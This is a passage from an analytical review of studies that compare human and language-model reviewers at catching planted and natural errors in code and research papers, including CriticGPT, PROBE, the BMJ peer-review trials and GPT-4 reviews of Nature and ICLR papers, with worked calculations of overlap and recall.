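McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them for tasks other than coding. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person re-examined the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person concluded that the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly low rating to only 6%.

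The critic does not necessarily find four times as many problems as a second person, because the two percentages have different denominators. The 24% is a share of the answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general. Out of 1,000 "flawless" answers, a second person would downgrade 60. If the critic reported problems in 250 of them, people would confirm 24% of those, which is also 60. If it reported problems in 500, people would confirm 120. The paper gives no figure for how often the critic reported a problem, so the comparison cannot show which method finds more.

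It does show that the critic is useful for choosing which answers to check again. Each confirmed problem is also one that the first contractor missed and the model found, although the critique may have persuaded some people to take a minor problem too seriously. Nobody tested whether a second person working alone would have found the same problems.

### What the study shows about overlap

Separate catch rates for humans and models don't show which bugs each caught. OpenAI probably had the data to work this out, since raters compared human and model reviews of the same code and judged whether each review had caught each known bug. But the paper reports only totals, and OpenAI did not release the data set.

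A contractor had already caught every one of the bugs that ChatGPT made by itself, so the critic's results on this set show how well it catches bugs that people find. Bugs that the contractor missed never entered the set, so the results can't show what the critic finds that people miss. McAleese and colleagues also found that these bugs were easier for people to spot than the inserted ones.

The inserted bugs avoid that problem, but the contractors selected them to be hard for models, keeping only bugs that the critic missed at least once in three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the bug passes this test with probability 1 − *p*³. That probability is 87.5% for a bug the critic catches half the time, 27% for one it catches 90% of the time, and 3% for one it catches 99% of the time. The test therefore removes most of the bugs that were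 easiest for the critic, many of which were probably easy for people too, so joint misses look more common than they would be among all the bugs that contractors might have inserted. No similar test removed bugs that people found easy.

This selection worked against the models, which makes their higher catch rate more impressive. But CriticGPT also had an advantage, because OpenAI had trained it on bugs inserted in the same way. That training can't explain why ordinary ChatGPT also beat the contractors.

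The human-model teams offer another hint about overlap. Each contractor in a team started from a review already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The deletions suggest that they were judging the comments, which would explain why the teams had fewer false alarms. They may have added few comments because they had little to contribute, or because they stopped looking once they had seen several plausible ones. Nobody recorded what the same people would have found starting from an empty review.

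### How model comments change where people look

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a better test of this, in which developers were assigned to review code with or without a model's comments. The researchers inserted 48 problems into 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. Developers worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from a review by ChatGPT with GPT-4 in another third, and started from a supposedly automatic review that listed every inserted problem in the rest.

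ChatGPT found 42% of the inserted problems on average. Developers found a median of 50%, whether they worked alone or started from ChatGPT's review. If the developers and ChatGPT had found problems independently, their separate reviews combined would have covered about 71%, since both would have missed only 0.50 × 0.58, or 29%. This estimate is rough because it mixes a median with a mean, but the assisted reviews fell well short of it.

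High overlap alone could produce this result, if ChatGPT mostly found problems that the developers would have found anyway. But its comments also seem to have narrowed their search. Developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371 and mostly stayed near the lines it had mentioned. On average, those who started from its reviews kept 7.1 of its 8.8 points and added about 4.7 of their own, while developers working alone made 7.7 points. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the automatic review only after they have finished their own.

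Most of the inserted problems were maintainability issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. Only 22% of the problems in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs were functional defects, so the experiment provides less evidence about bugs than the total of 48 suggests. ChatGPT missed some plain bugs, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16. Tufano and colleagues do not report how many of the developers caught the problems ChatGPT missed.

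Assistance from a model made human reviews more comprehensive in OpenAI's experiment, but in Tufano and colleagues' experiment it did not increase the share of inserted problems found. The strength of the model may explain the difference. CriticGPT outperformed OpenAI's contractors, and teams of contractors and CriticGPT performed at about its level. ChatGPT found somewhat fewer of the inserted problems than Tufano and colleagues' developers did, and developers who had its help performed at the level of those working alone. The human-model pair did not clearly outperform its stronger member at finding problems in either experiment.

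### Errors that experts have marked

Later experiments with known bugs have mostly tested people or models separately. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed code with inserted faults, to test whether a label saying that a model had written the code changed how they read it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested only models, on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts with 150 planted defects. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that Claude 5.5 models accepted at least 45% of 55 faulty patches at every effort setting, but it included no human reviewers for comparison.

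*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports human and model results on the same kinds of task. It compiles five collections of problems with detailed solutions. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and marked the errors in the flawed ones. The code collection, Python650, contains short programs and model-written arguments that a given program is right or wrong. In some tasks, the reviewer judges whether the program is correct. In others, the reviewer has to explain what is wrong with an argument about the program.

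| Task in Python650 | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a program is correct (F1 score) | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Explain the error in an argument with the wrong verdict | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Explain the error in an argument with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. Experts and the best model were about equally good at judging programs, and the model was better at explaining the faults in arguments. Its lead on the explanations is uncertain because another model graded each one against a single expert's account of the error, and experts often described the errors differently.

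The scores are totals, so they don't show which errors both sides missed, but the last two rows suggest that some errors are harder for both. Recchia and colleagues examined common failures and found that both models and experts often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right verdict. In an equal mix of the two kinds of argument, this shared difficulty would lead both sides to miss the same 27% of errors, even if their misses were independent within each kind. If their misses were independent across the whole mix, the overlap would be 24%. The real overlap could be higher than 27%, because difficulty also varies within each kind.

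### Bugs from project histories

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a bug-by-bug comparison with current models. It uses 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a known, natural bug. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the merge. In the other half, the bug passed review and somebody reported it later, and the researchers traced it back to the pull request that introduced it.

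Ten models then reviewed the pull requests without being told that there was a bug to find. A model received credit if the known bug was among the five findings that it ranked as most serious. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that they had missed. With 500 pull requests in each half, that gives the following counts:

| | Model found it | Model missed it |
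|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers found it before the merge | 398 | 102 |
| Human reviewers missed it | 321 | 179 |

Together, the human reviewers and the model found 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the model alone. These totals depend on the researchers' decision to use equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed, which fixes the human catch rate at 50%. The totals will differ for projects whose reviewers catch more or fewer bugs.

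The difference between the rows does not depend on that decision. The odds that the model found a bug were about 3.9 to 1 if a human reviewer had caught it and 1.8 to 1 if not. The human and model reviewers both missed 179 bugs in this sample, compared with about 140 if their misses had been independent. All ten models did better on the bugs that people had caught, which suggests that bugs people struggle to find in review also tend to be hard for models.

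Errors in the data could account for some of this gap. Tracing a later bug to its origin sometimes leads to the wrong pull request, where the model has no bug to find. Yang and colleagues checked 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable. If 7.5% of all 1,000 bugs were invalid and, in the worst case, all of those were in the half that human reviewers missed, Claude Opus 5 would have found about 76% of the valid bugs in that half, which would nearly close the gap. The gap would still be large for the older Claude Opus 4.8, which found 70% of the bugs that people caught and would have found about 55% of the valid ones they missed.

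The human reviewers and the models also differed in the kinds of bug they found. After adjusting for other features of the code, Yang and colleagues found that people did relatively better on maintainability problems and relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability problems. The result for severe bugs may partly reflect how the researchers built their list of bugs. A bug missed in review could enter the list only if someone later reported and fixed it, which is more likely for a serious bug.

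The projects were public, so the models may have seen some of the fixes during training. On 800 further pull requests from two private company projects, recall fell by as much as 25.5%. Fewer of the bugs in the private projects were visible in the changed lines alone, which explained about a fifth of the drop.

Models do much worse when nobody points them to the change that contains the bug. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took snapshots of 20 open-source projects from the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models searched the snapshots, one group of files at a time. The best result was from GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 20.8% of these bugs. In every run, at least 91.9% of the model's findings matched none of the maintainers' fixes.

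Most of the unmatched findings were real bugs. A panel of language models, including some of those under test, confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings sampled from nine models. The researchers had told the panel to demonstrate each bug on a real user input. A human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings for which both reached a verdict. Errors in arithmetic and comparisons made up a larger share of the models' findings (18.5%) than of the maintainers' fixes (9.9%). Failures to handle a kind of input the code was supposed to support made up a smaller share of the models' findings (7.7%) than of the maintainers' fixes (18.0%).

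This is evidence that people and models find different bugs, but the people in *PROBE* were maintainers, who can learn of bugs from users and from running the software as well as from reading code. The bugs they fixed included more that appear only in a particular environment or when someone looks at the output. A human reviewer who only reads the code might miss many of the same bugs as the models.

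The models resembled one another much more closely. Paina and colleagues compared nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna with the results of other models. When all nine runs found a bug that the maintainers later fixed, another model found it 87% of the time, compared with only 5% when none of the runs did. Adding a second model therefore finds few of the bugs that repeated runs of the first miss.

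## Experiments with errors planted in papers

Researchers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, planted errors in manuscripts long before language models could review papers. The journal's reviewers missed most of the errors. In October 2026, another team tested language models on the same manuscripts, and the best models found nearly all the errors.

### What medical reviewers caught

In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group did not know they were in a study, but the averages reported for the groups all fell between 1.7 and 2.1, so knowing about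 the study probably does not explain the low numbers.

In a later, larger trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*) took three published reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign people to treatments by chance. They disguised the reports' origin and planted nine major and five minor flaws in each. Just over 600 reviewers agreed to take part. They received the papers one at a time over several months, with the journal's standard guidance, and knew that the papers were part of a study. Two researchers independently counted the major flaws mentioned in each review, and their counts agreed closely.

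*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), by Schroter, Black and colleagues, reports which planted flaws human reviewers caught in three papers. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major flaws in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. In all three papers, they reported biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns people to groups, more often than any other flaw. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were especially likely to miss flaws concerning the context of the study.

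Schroter and colleagues point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough flaws to recommend rejection. That can't fully explain why reviewers missed flaws, because those who did not recommend rejection found fewer than those who did, although they had more reason to keep looking.

Reviewers also differed widely in how many flaws they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 flaws for the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each flaw independently, it would be only about 1.4. Some reviewers must therefore have been much more thorough than others, so a model that beats the average reviewer may not beat the best ones by nearly as much.

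### The same manuscripts read by language models

Brian and colleagues, from Canada, Singapore and the United States, described the October 2026 experiment in a preprint. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article on the Russian science site N+1, reports that the team gave 15 models two sets of manuscripts. One set came from the *BMJ* trial. The other consisted of randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of flaw. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, graded each review against a fixed answer key, with the reviewer's identity hidden.

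Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, states that the weakest model found 53% of the flaws and the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%. On the newer papers, Claude Opus 5.5 found 99%. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. The models took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per manuscript. People found 27%, a figure that seems to come from the original *BMJ* reviewers. It is slightly below the 29% to 33% of major flaws those reviewers found, perhaps because it also counts minor flaws.

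The *BMJ* had put its test papers and descriptions of the planted flaws on its website, so the models could have seen them in training. But Claude Opus 5.5 did just as well on new manuscripts from 2026, so memory of the old answers can't explain its score. Anthropic also made the graders, which could have favoured its model, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly as high.

The comparison with people is less reliable because the human reviewers wrote their reviews more than 20 years earlier and never saw the new manuscripts. Nobody knows how specialists would do on those manuscripts today.

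Both news reports give only totals, not which flaws the people and models each found. The totals do limit how much a human reviewer could add. If a model finds 96% of the flaws, a person can add at most the remaining 4%. If the model finds 53% and the person 27%, the person could add between 0 and 27 percentage points, and the two together would miss between 20% and 47%. The overlap therefore matters a lot for the weakest model and very little for the strongest, at least for flaws like these.

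### Flaws planted by models

Planting flaws by hand is slow. Liu and Shah made only 13 flawed papers for an early test of GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers now use language models to write the flaws for larger collections.

For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues started with papers that ICML accepted in 2025, because a serious error in the original could distract a model from the planted one. They chose papers first posted after January 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 then rewrote passages to invalidate one of a paper's main claims, and further steps filtered out trivial edits. This produced 713 versions, each with one planted flaw.

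The model under test lists the passages most likely to contain an error, in order of likelihood. It scores a hit if the planted flaw is in one of its top three passages or, under a looser standard, its top ten.

| Model | Flaw in top 3 passages | Flaw in top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
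| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

In about half of the cases where GPT-5 found the flaw, it ranked at least three other passages higher. Some of those passages may have contained real problems already in the original paper, and others were probably false alarms, but the score does not distinguish them. A model can also get credit for selecting the right passage for the wrong reason, just as two comments on the same line of code can describe different bugs.

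In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted many flaws in each paper instead of one. They used 220 papers selected for talks at the 2025 ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Several language models each produced corrupted versions with about 15 flaws per paper, more than ten of which passed quality checks. The flaws fall into eight categories and range from honest mistakes to misconduct. A reader can find some of them only by comparing distant sections, for example when an abstract claims more than the experiments support. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to determine which of a reviewer's findings matched a planted flaw.

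When models read each paper in a single pass, GPT-5 had the highest recall, at 51.4%. Its recall rose to 62% when it reviewed each paper section by section with a shared summary of the whole document. Tu and colleagues found that this summary was essential for finding flaws spread across a paper.

The models were better at spotting explicit contradictions, faulty logic in the methods and missing ethical disclosures than at spotting exaggeration, such as a claim slightly stronger than the evidence allows. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two passages, but to spot exaggeration they have to judge how much the evidence supports.

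On average, the models found 62% of the flaws that GPT-5 had planted but only 43% of those that Grok 4 had planted. Models often had higher precision on flaws they had planted themselves. If models recognise model-written mistakes more easily, these tests may overstate how well they would find human authors' mistakes. Neither benchmark tested human reviewers, so neither shows whether people would catch the flaws that models miss.

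### Why detection rates differ so much

Results from other recent tests vary just as much. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested general models and two commercial review tools. Hamroun (2026) planted one flaw in each of 200 articles from leading journals and tested four models. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) gave two models 165 ICLR 2026 submissions and counted how many verified errors they detected.

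| Test | Material | Share of flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Brian and colleagues | Clinical trials with 14 types of flaw | 53–96% |
| Litvak | 10 psychology papers with 100 flaws | 30–71% |
| Hamroun | 200 journal articles with one flaw each | 17.0–60.5% |
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning papers with one flaw each | 19.8–39.1% (top ten passages) |
| Alharbi | 165 conference submissions | 12.1% (22.2% with an instruction to verify) |

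Much of the difference comes from the models. Alharbi used two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, which are far weaker than Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. Xi and colleagues tested the leading models of autumn 2025, after replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often failed to detect any errors, with Sonnet 4.5. In Litvak's test, the best system found more than twice as many errors as the worst in the same papers.

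The clinical-trial flaws may also have been easier to find. They included biased allocation to groups and problems with ethical approval, which a careful reader would check in any trial, so a model can look for them without understanding the particular study deeply. But each flaw in *FLAWS* undermines a specific claim in a specific paper, so there is no standard list to check.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted flaws in astrophysics and machine learning papers and found that the type of flaw can strongly affect detection rates. GPT-5.5, writing free-form reviews, found 60.5% of all the flaws but only 22.2% of the hardest type. Almost every system did better on blatant flaws than on subtle ones, but the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the most subtle flaws, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones.

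Omissions seem especially hard to find. All seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were made by deleting information from a paper. Tu and colleagues, however, found that models readily noticed missing ethical disclosures, probably because readers expect an ethics statement in certain studies and notice when it is absent. If an author removes a detail that readers don't expect, such as an extra measurement that did not support the hypothesis, the remaining text may look complete.

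The number of flaws per paper also affects the score. A reviewer can find serious problems almost anywhere in a paper with 14 planted flaws, but may report ordinary limitations instead of the single flaw planted in an otherwise sound article. This may partly explain why Hamroun's models did worse than those that read the clinical trials. It would also fit the *FLAWS* results, where GPT-5 often listed the planted flaw below other suspected errors.

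The best system in Litvak's test found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. This differs from the *PROBE* results on code, where a second model rarely found bugs that repeated runs of the first had missed. However, pooling the systems' output could also have pooled their false alarms, which Litvak did not count for any system.

### Looking for errors and writing a review

Models find more flaws when asked to look for them. Xi and colleagues report that in Liu and Shah's test, GPT-4 struggled when asked to review the 13 papers as a whole but did better when told to find errors. When Alharbi added a sentence telling the models to verify the paper, the share of errors they detected rose from 12.1% to 22.2%.

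An ordinary review summarises the paper and comments on its novelty, clarity and importance as well as its correctness, which leaves less room for checking each step. A model can write a convincing review without testing whether the results in the abstract follow from the experiments. Telling the model to find errors makes that checking its main task. Xi and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers have a similar problem and assess each criterion less well when they must judge several at once.

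Tu and colleagues built a reviewing system around this idea. It drafts a review, searches separately for errors, and then revises the draft using what it found. Its reviews were consistently stricter than those from other automated systems, though not necessarily more accurate, because false alarms can also make a review stricter.

Comparisons between people and models could be unfair if their instructions differ. The *BMJ* reviewers received ordinary guidance for writing a review, so a model told to hunt for errors would have an easier task. But the training in Schroter and colleagues' trial suggests that better instructions would not have closed the gap. Before the second paper, one group attended a full-day workshop and another studied a training package at home, both on how to appraise a randomised trial.

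| Reviewers of the second paper | Major flaws found, out of nine |
|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 (24%) |
| Workshop | 2.96 (33%) |
| Training package at home | 3.14 (35%) |

The gain was similar in size to the one from Alharbi's added sentence, about ten percentage points, and had largely disappeared six months later. Even right after training, people found far fewer flaws than the weakest model in the clinical-trial experiment, which found 53%.

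### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Experimenters can plant only flaws that they can introduce by editing a paper and describe in an answer key. Many real flaws don't meet these conditions. For example, a study may ask a question that doesn't matter, or use a method that can't answer it. Creating such a flaw would mean rewriting the whole paper, and experts might disagree about whether it was a flaw. Planted flaws are therefore usually local and checkable, which suits language models because they can compare every sentence with every other without fatigue.

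Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts that spotting errors is a strength of AI but argues that the clinical-trial experiment has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. Authors there must usually answer every comment, so a long review that misses the central scientific issues does harm. Li describes seeing an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper. A test that counts only planted flaws does not penalise such a review for its other comments.

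How much this matters depends on what share of the important flaws are of the plantable kind. Suppose a model finds 96% of those and a person finds 27%, as in the clinical-trial experiment. Suppose also that the model finds only 20% of the broader flaws, such as a weak research question, and the person finds 50%. These last two numbers are invented. If a share *s* of all flaws is plantable, the two would find equally many when

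0.96*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*) = 0.27*s* + 0.50(1 − *s*)

The solution is *s* = 0.30, so the model would find more flaws overall if more than about 30% of them were plantable. The person would still be useful above or below that percentage, because the person is better at finding the broader flaws. Experiments with planted flaws cannot provide real values to replace the invented numbers.

The best reply to Li is that a local flaw can invalidate a paper's main result. If a clinical trial assigned healthier patients to the new treatment, its main result may be worthless even if the research question was good. The *BMJ* experiments show that reviewers often fail to report such flaws, even when they know they are being studied. Schroter and colleagues singled out flaws in the context of the study as ones that reviewers tended to miss, so the reviewers didn't make up for it with a better grasp of the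 wider picture. This reply justifies using a model to check for errors, but it doesn't show that a model can replace a reviewer who judges whether the work is worth publishing.

Another problem is that an edit meant to weaken an experiment might be a defensible choice or even an improvement, and the original paper might already have had the same fault. Without a check for this, a reviewer would lose marks for correctly ignoring a harmless edit. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test built on published machine learning experiments, has people do this check. They compare the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one before learning what changed. They then judge whether the planted flaw was valid, ambiguous or invalid.

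Planted-flaw tests also need papers with nothing planted in them, because a reviewer that objects to everything will find many flaws. In an extreme example, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether published articles contained "clear errors", and all three said that most did. Gemma 3 27B said so about almost every article. A check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases, both too complex to settle. A yes-or-no answer is easier to get wrong than a specific criticism, but the result shows why a high detection rate means little without a count of false alarms.

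Using papers with known natural errors would avoid artificial edits. Researchers have collected such papers from withdrawn preprints and from PubPeer, a site where readers report problems in published papers. According to Xi and colleagues, these collections are small and hard to use because withdrawal notes often do not identify the exact error, the papers may contain other, unrecorded errors, and PubPeer comments can themselves be mistaken. One collection that human annotators checked contains only 91 errors in 83 papers.

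## Model and human reviews of the same paper, compared by their text

Many of the faults that reviewers complain about, such as a weak research question, are hard to plant in a paper. Researchers can study them by having a model review papers that people have already reviewed and comparing the two sets of criticisms. Because the human reviews already exist, this works on thousands of papers. But most of these studies don't check whether the criticisms are correct, so a criticism that only one side makes could be a flaw that the other side missed, a matter of taste or a false alarm.

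### GPT-4 against reviewers for *Nature* journals and ICLR

Later comparisons followed the design of a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024. They used 3,096 papers from 15 *Nature* family journals, with 8,745 human reviews, and 1,709 ICLR papers, with 6,505 human reviews. The *Nature* papers had all been accepted, but some of the ICLR papers had been rejected. GPT-4 could not have memorised the reviews, because its training data ended in September 2021, before they appeared.

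For each paper, a program extracted the title, abstract, figure and table captions, and main text from the PDF and gave them to GPT-4. GPT-4 then wrote a review in a single pass under four headings: significance and novelty, reasons to accept, reasons to reject, and suggestions for improvement. The researchers split and matched the comments as described earlier. Their shuffled control showed that generic remarks explained little of the agreement.

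The table gives the share of GPT-4's comments that an individual human reviewer also made. The last column gives the same figure for two human reviewers, corrected for the number of comments.

| Papers | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* family | 30.85% | 28.58% |
| ICLR, all papers | 39.23% | 35.25% |
| ICLR, accepted for a talk | 30.63% | 23.54% |
| ICLR, accepted as a spotlight | 32.12% | 24.52% |
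| ICLR, rejected | 47.09% | 43.80% |

The study's abstract gives 43.80% as the overlap between GPT-4 and human reviewers on rejected papers, but the detailed results give that figure as the overlap between pairs of human reviewers.

### Why "comparable to human overlap" still means mostly different criticisms

Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped with each other. Both overlaps were low. For *Nature* papers, a given human reviewer made about three of every ten comments that GPT-4 made, and about three of every ten that another human reviewer made.

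The overlap between two reviews depended more on the journal than on whether the second reviewer was a person or a model. GPT-4's overlap with a human reviewer ranged from 15.58% at *Communications Materials* to 39.16% at *Nature*, and the overlap between human reviewers largely followed the same pattern. A single percentage for human-model overlap therefore reflects the papers and the style of reviewing as much as it reflects the model.

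Overlap is higher when all of a paper's human reviewers are counted together. On the *Nature* papers, 57.55% of GPT-4's comments matched a comment from at least one reviewer, and on the ICLR papers 77.18% did. The *Nature* papers had about 2.8 reviews each. If each reviewer had independently made 30.85% of GPT-4's comments, about 65% of the comments would have matched at least one reviewer. For ICLR, with 3.8 reviews per paper, the same calculation gives 85%. Both actual figures are lower, which suggests that reviewers of the same paper tended to match the same GPT-4 comments.

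An editor could have learned something new only from the unmatched comments, which were 42% of the total for *Nature* and 23% for ICLR. The text alone can't show how many of those comments were right.

GPT-4 covered even less of what the humans wrote. For the *Nature* papers, it raised 21.23% of the points in the first quarter of a human review and 16.74% of those in the second quarter, and the share fell further after that. The average over the four quarters is less than 18%. An editor who replaced one of these reviewers with GPT-4 would have lost more than four-fifths of that reviewer's points, though other reviewers would have made some of them too.

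Those other reviewers matter because GPT-4 was more likely to raise a point when several people had made it. At ICLR, it raised 15% of the points made by only one reviewer, 26% of those made by two and 39% of those made by three or more. This fits the *Nature* results described earlier. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 recognises major issues. It also means GPT-4 was most likely to repeat points that a panel of human reviewers would have covered without it.

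### More agreement on weaker papers

GPT-4 and a human reviewer agreed more on rejected ICLR papers than on those accepted for talks, and so did pairs of human reviewers. Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have more obvious flaws, which any reviewer is likely to notice. In the terms used earlier, these flaws have low difficulty for both people and models.

Another possible reason is that reviewers probably write more criticisms of a weak paper, which gives each GPT-4 comment more chances to match one. The correction for length would not remove this effect, because it limits the number of comments from only one of the two humans in each pair.

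Even on the rejected papers, more than half of GPT-4's comments did not match a given reviewer's, and on the best papers about 69% did not. Strong papers have fewer obvious faults, so more of the reviewers' comments on them may concern subtle problems or personal preferences. Low overlap on these papers could mean that a second reviewer is especially valuable or that the criticisms are less reliable.

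### Newer models and the versions that reviewers read

Many collections of reviewed papers contain each paper's final version, in which the authors have already fixed some of what the reviewers criticised. A model that reads this version can't find those flaws, so its overlap with the reviewers looks too low. For their August 2026 study, Fichtl and colleagues collected the versions that reviewers had seen. They used 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, of which 29 were rejected, and 31 papers on machine learning that *Nature Communications* later published. GPT-5 and two open models, Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Scout, reviewed each paper without access to the web.

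With access to the full paper, another model, GPT-5.5, split the reviews into single points, labelled each as a strength or a weakness, and matched points across reviews. Fichtl and colleagues then measured coverage as the share of weaknesses raised by a paper's human reviewers that the reviewing model also raised. For comparison, they held out one human review at a time and measured how many of the weaknesses raised by the other human reviewers it covered.

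| | ICLR 2026 | *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by GPT-5 | 52% | 33% |
| Coverage by another human | 27% | 14% |
| Average length of a GPT-5 review | 3,447 words | 1,306 words |
| Average length of a human review | 454 words | 550 words |

GPT-5 covered about twice as many of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised as another human did, but its reviews were far longer. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of weaknesses in each review, so GPT-5 was no better than a person at choosing the few criticisms that other reviewers would also choose. Its higher coverage still helps an editor who receives the whole review, although someone has to check a much longer list.

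Coverage was lower at *Nature Communications* than at ICLR for both people and models. GPT-5's reviews were shorter there, which may explain part of its drop, but the human reviews were slightly longer. Journal editors often choose reviewers with different specialities, which would make their criticisms less alike. Including rejected papers probably also raised agreement at ICLR, as it did in the earlier study.

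These percentages are not directly comparable with the 31% and 39% for GPT-4, which are shares of the model's comments. The closest figures from the earlier study are that GPT-4 made less than 18% of the points in a *Nature*-family review and 15% to 39% of those at ICLR, depending on how many reviewers had made the point. GPT-5 seems to cover more of what people write than GPT-4 did, but its reviews were long, and the two studies matched criticisms differently.

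Fichtl and colleagues counted only weaknesses because broad praise matches almost anything. On one paper, a single general strength named by Llama 4 Scout matched six specific strengths listed by human reviewers, so the model would have received credit for all six. Counting strengths would also have combined praise and criticism, which people and models gave in different proportions. People named 2.3 weaknesses for every strength, GPT-5 named 1.6, and the open models named more strengths than weaknesses.

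GPT-5.5 also rated how serious each human criticism was. A weakness counted as "essential" if, according to the review, the paper's conclusions or acceptance depended on fixing it.

| Seriousness of the human criticism | Number | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 514 | 46% | 26% | 22% |
| Recommended | 1,536 | 34% | 22% | 23% |
| Minor | 382 | 12% | 2% | 1% |

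GPT-5 covered serious criticisms more often than minor ones, so its agreement with people did not come mainly from trivial remarks. However, it failed to raise 54% of the criticisms in the most serious group. Some of these criticisms may have been wrong, since GPT-5.5 classified them from the review text alone and could not check them against the paper.

The averages are also more reliable than the individual matches behind them. Fichtl and colleagues repeated the matching with a cheaper method that compares numerical representations of each sentence's meaning. Average coverage was 36% instead of 37%, but the two methods often disagreed about which criticisms a person and a model shared. Their agreement on the matched pairs was only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

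### Counting the valid flaws that either side raised

*PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to remove invalid criticisms before comparing the reviewers. The study took 200 papers each from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025, and ran five automated reviewing systems on the text of each paper, without its figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, then grouped the criticisms from all the human and automated reviews of a paper, discarded those it classified as invalid, and labelled the rest critical or minor. A critical flaw was one that required new experiments, a revised proof or a change to the main claims.

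Recall here is the share of this combined list that a reviewer had raised:

| Reviewer | Critical flaws | Minor flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA-E | 19.7% | 20.8% |

Reviewer2 first writes questions about different aspects of a paper and then answers them, which produces a long list of criticisms. Its recall of critical flaws was about twice that of the human reviewers, while three of the other four systems did worse than the humans. None of the five was a frontier system, and they ran mostly on open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the table gives little evidence of what the strongest current models would find.

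These recall figures mean something different from those in experiments with planted flaws. The list contains only flaws that some reviewer raised, so the design can't reveal flaws that everyone missed. A reviewer who raises many valid flaws that the others missed also lowers the others' recall. If the humans raise ten valid flaws and the systems raise nothing new, the humans' recall is 100%. If one system then adds 20 new valid flaws, the humans' recall falls to 33%, although they found the same ten flaws.

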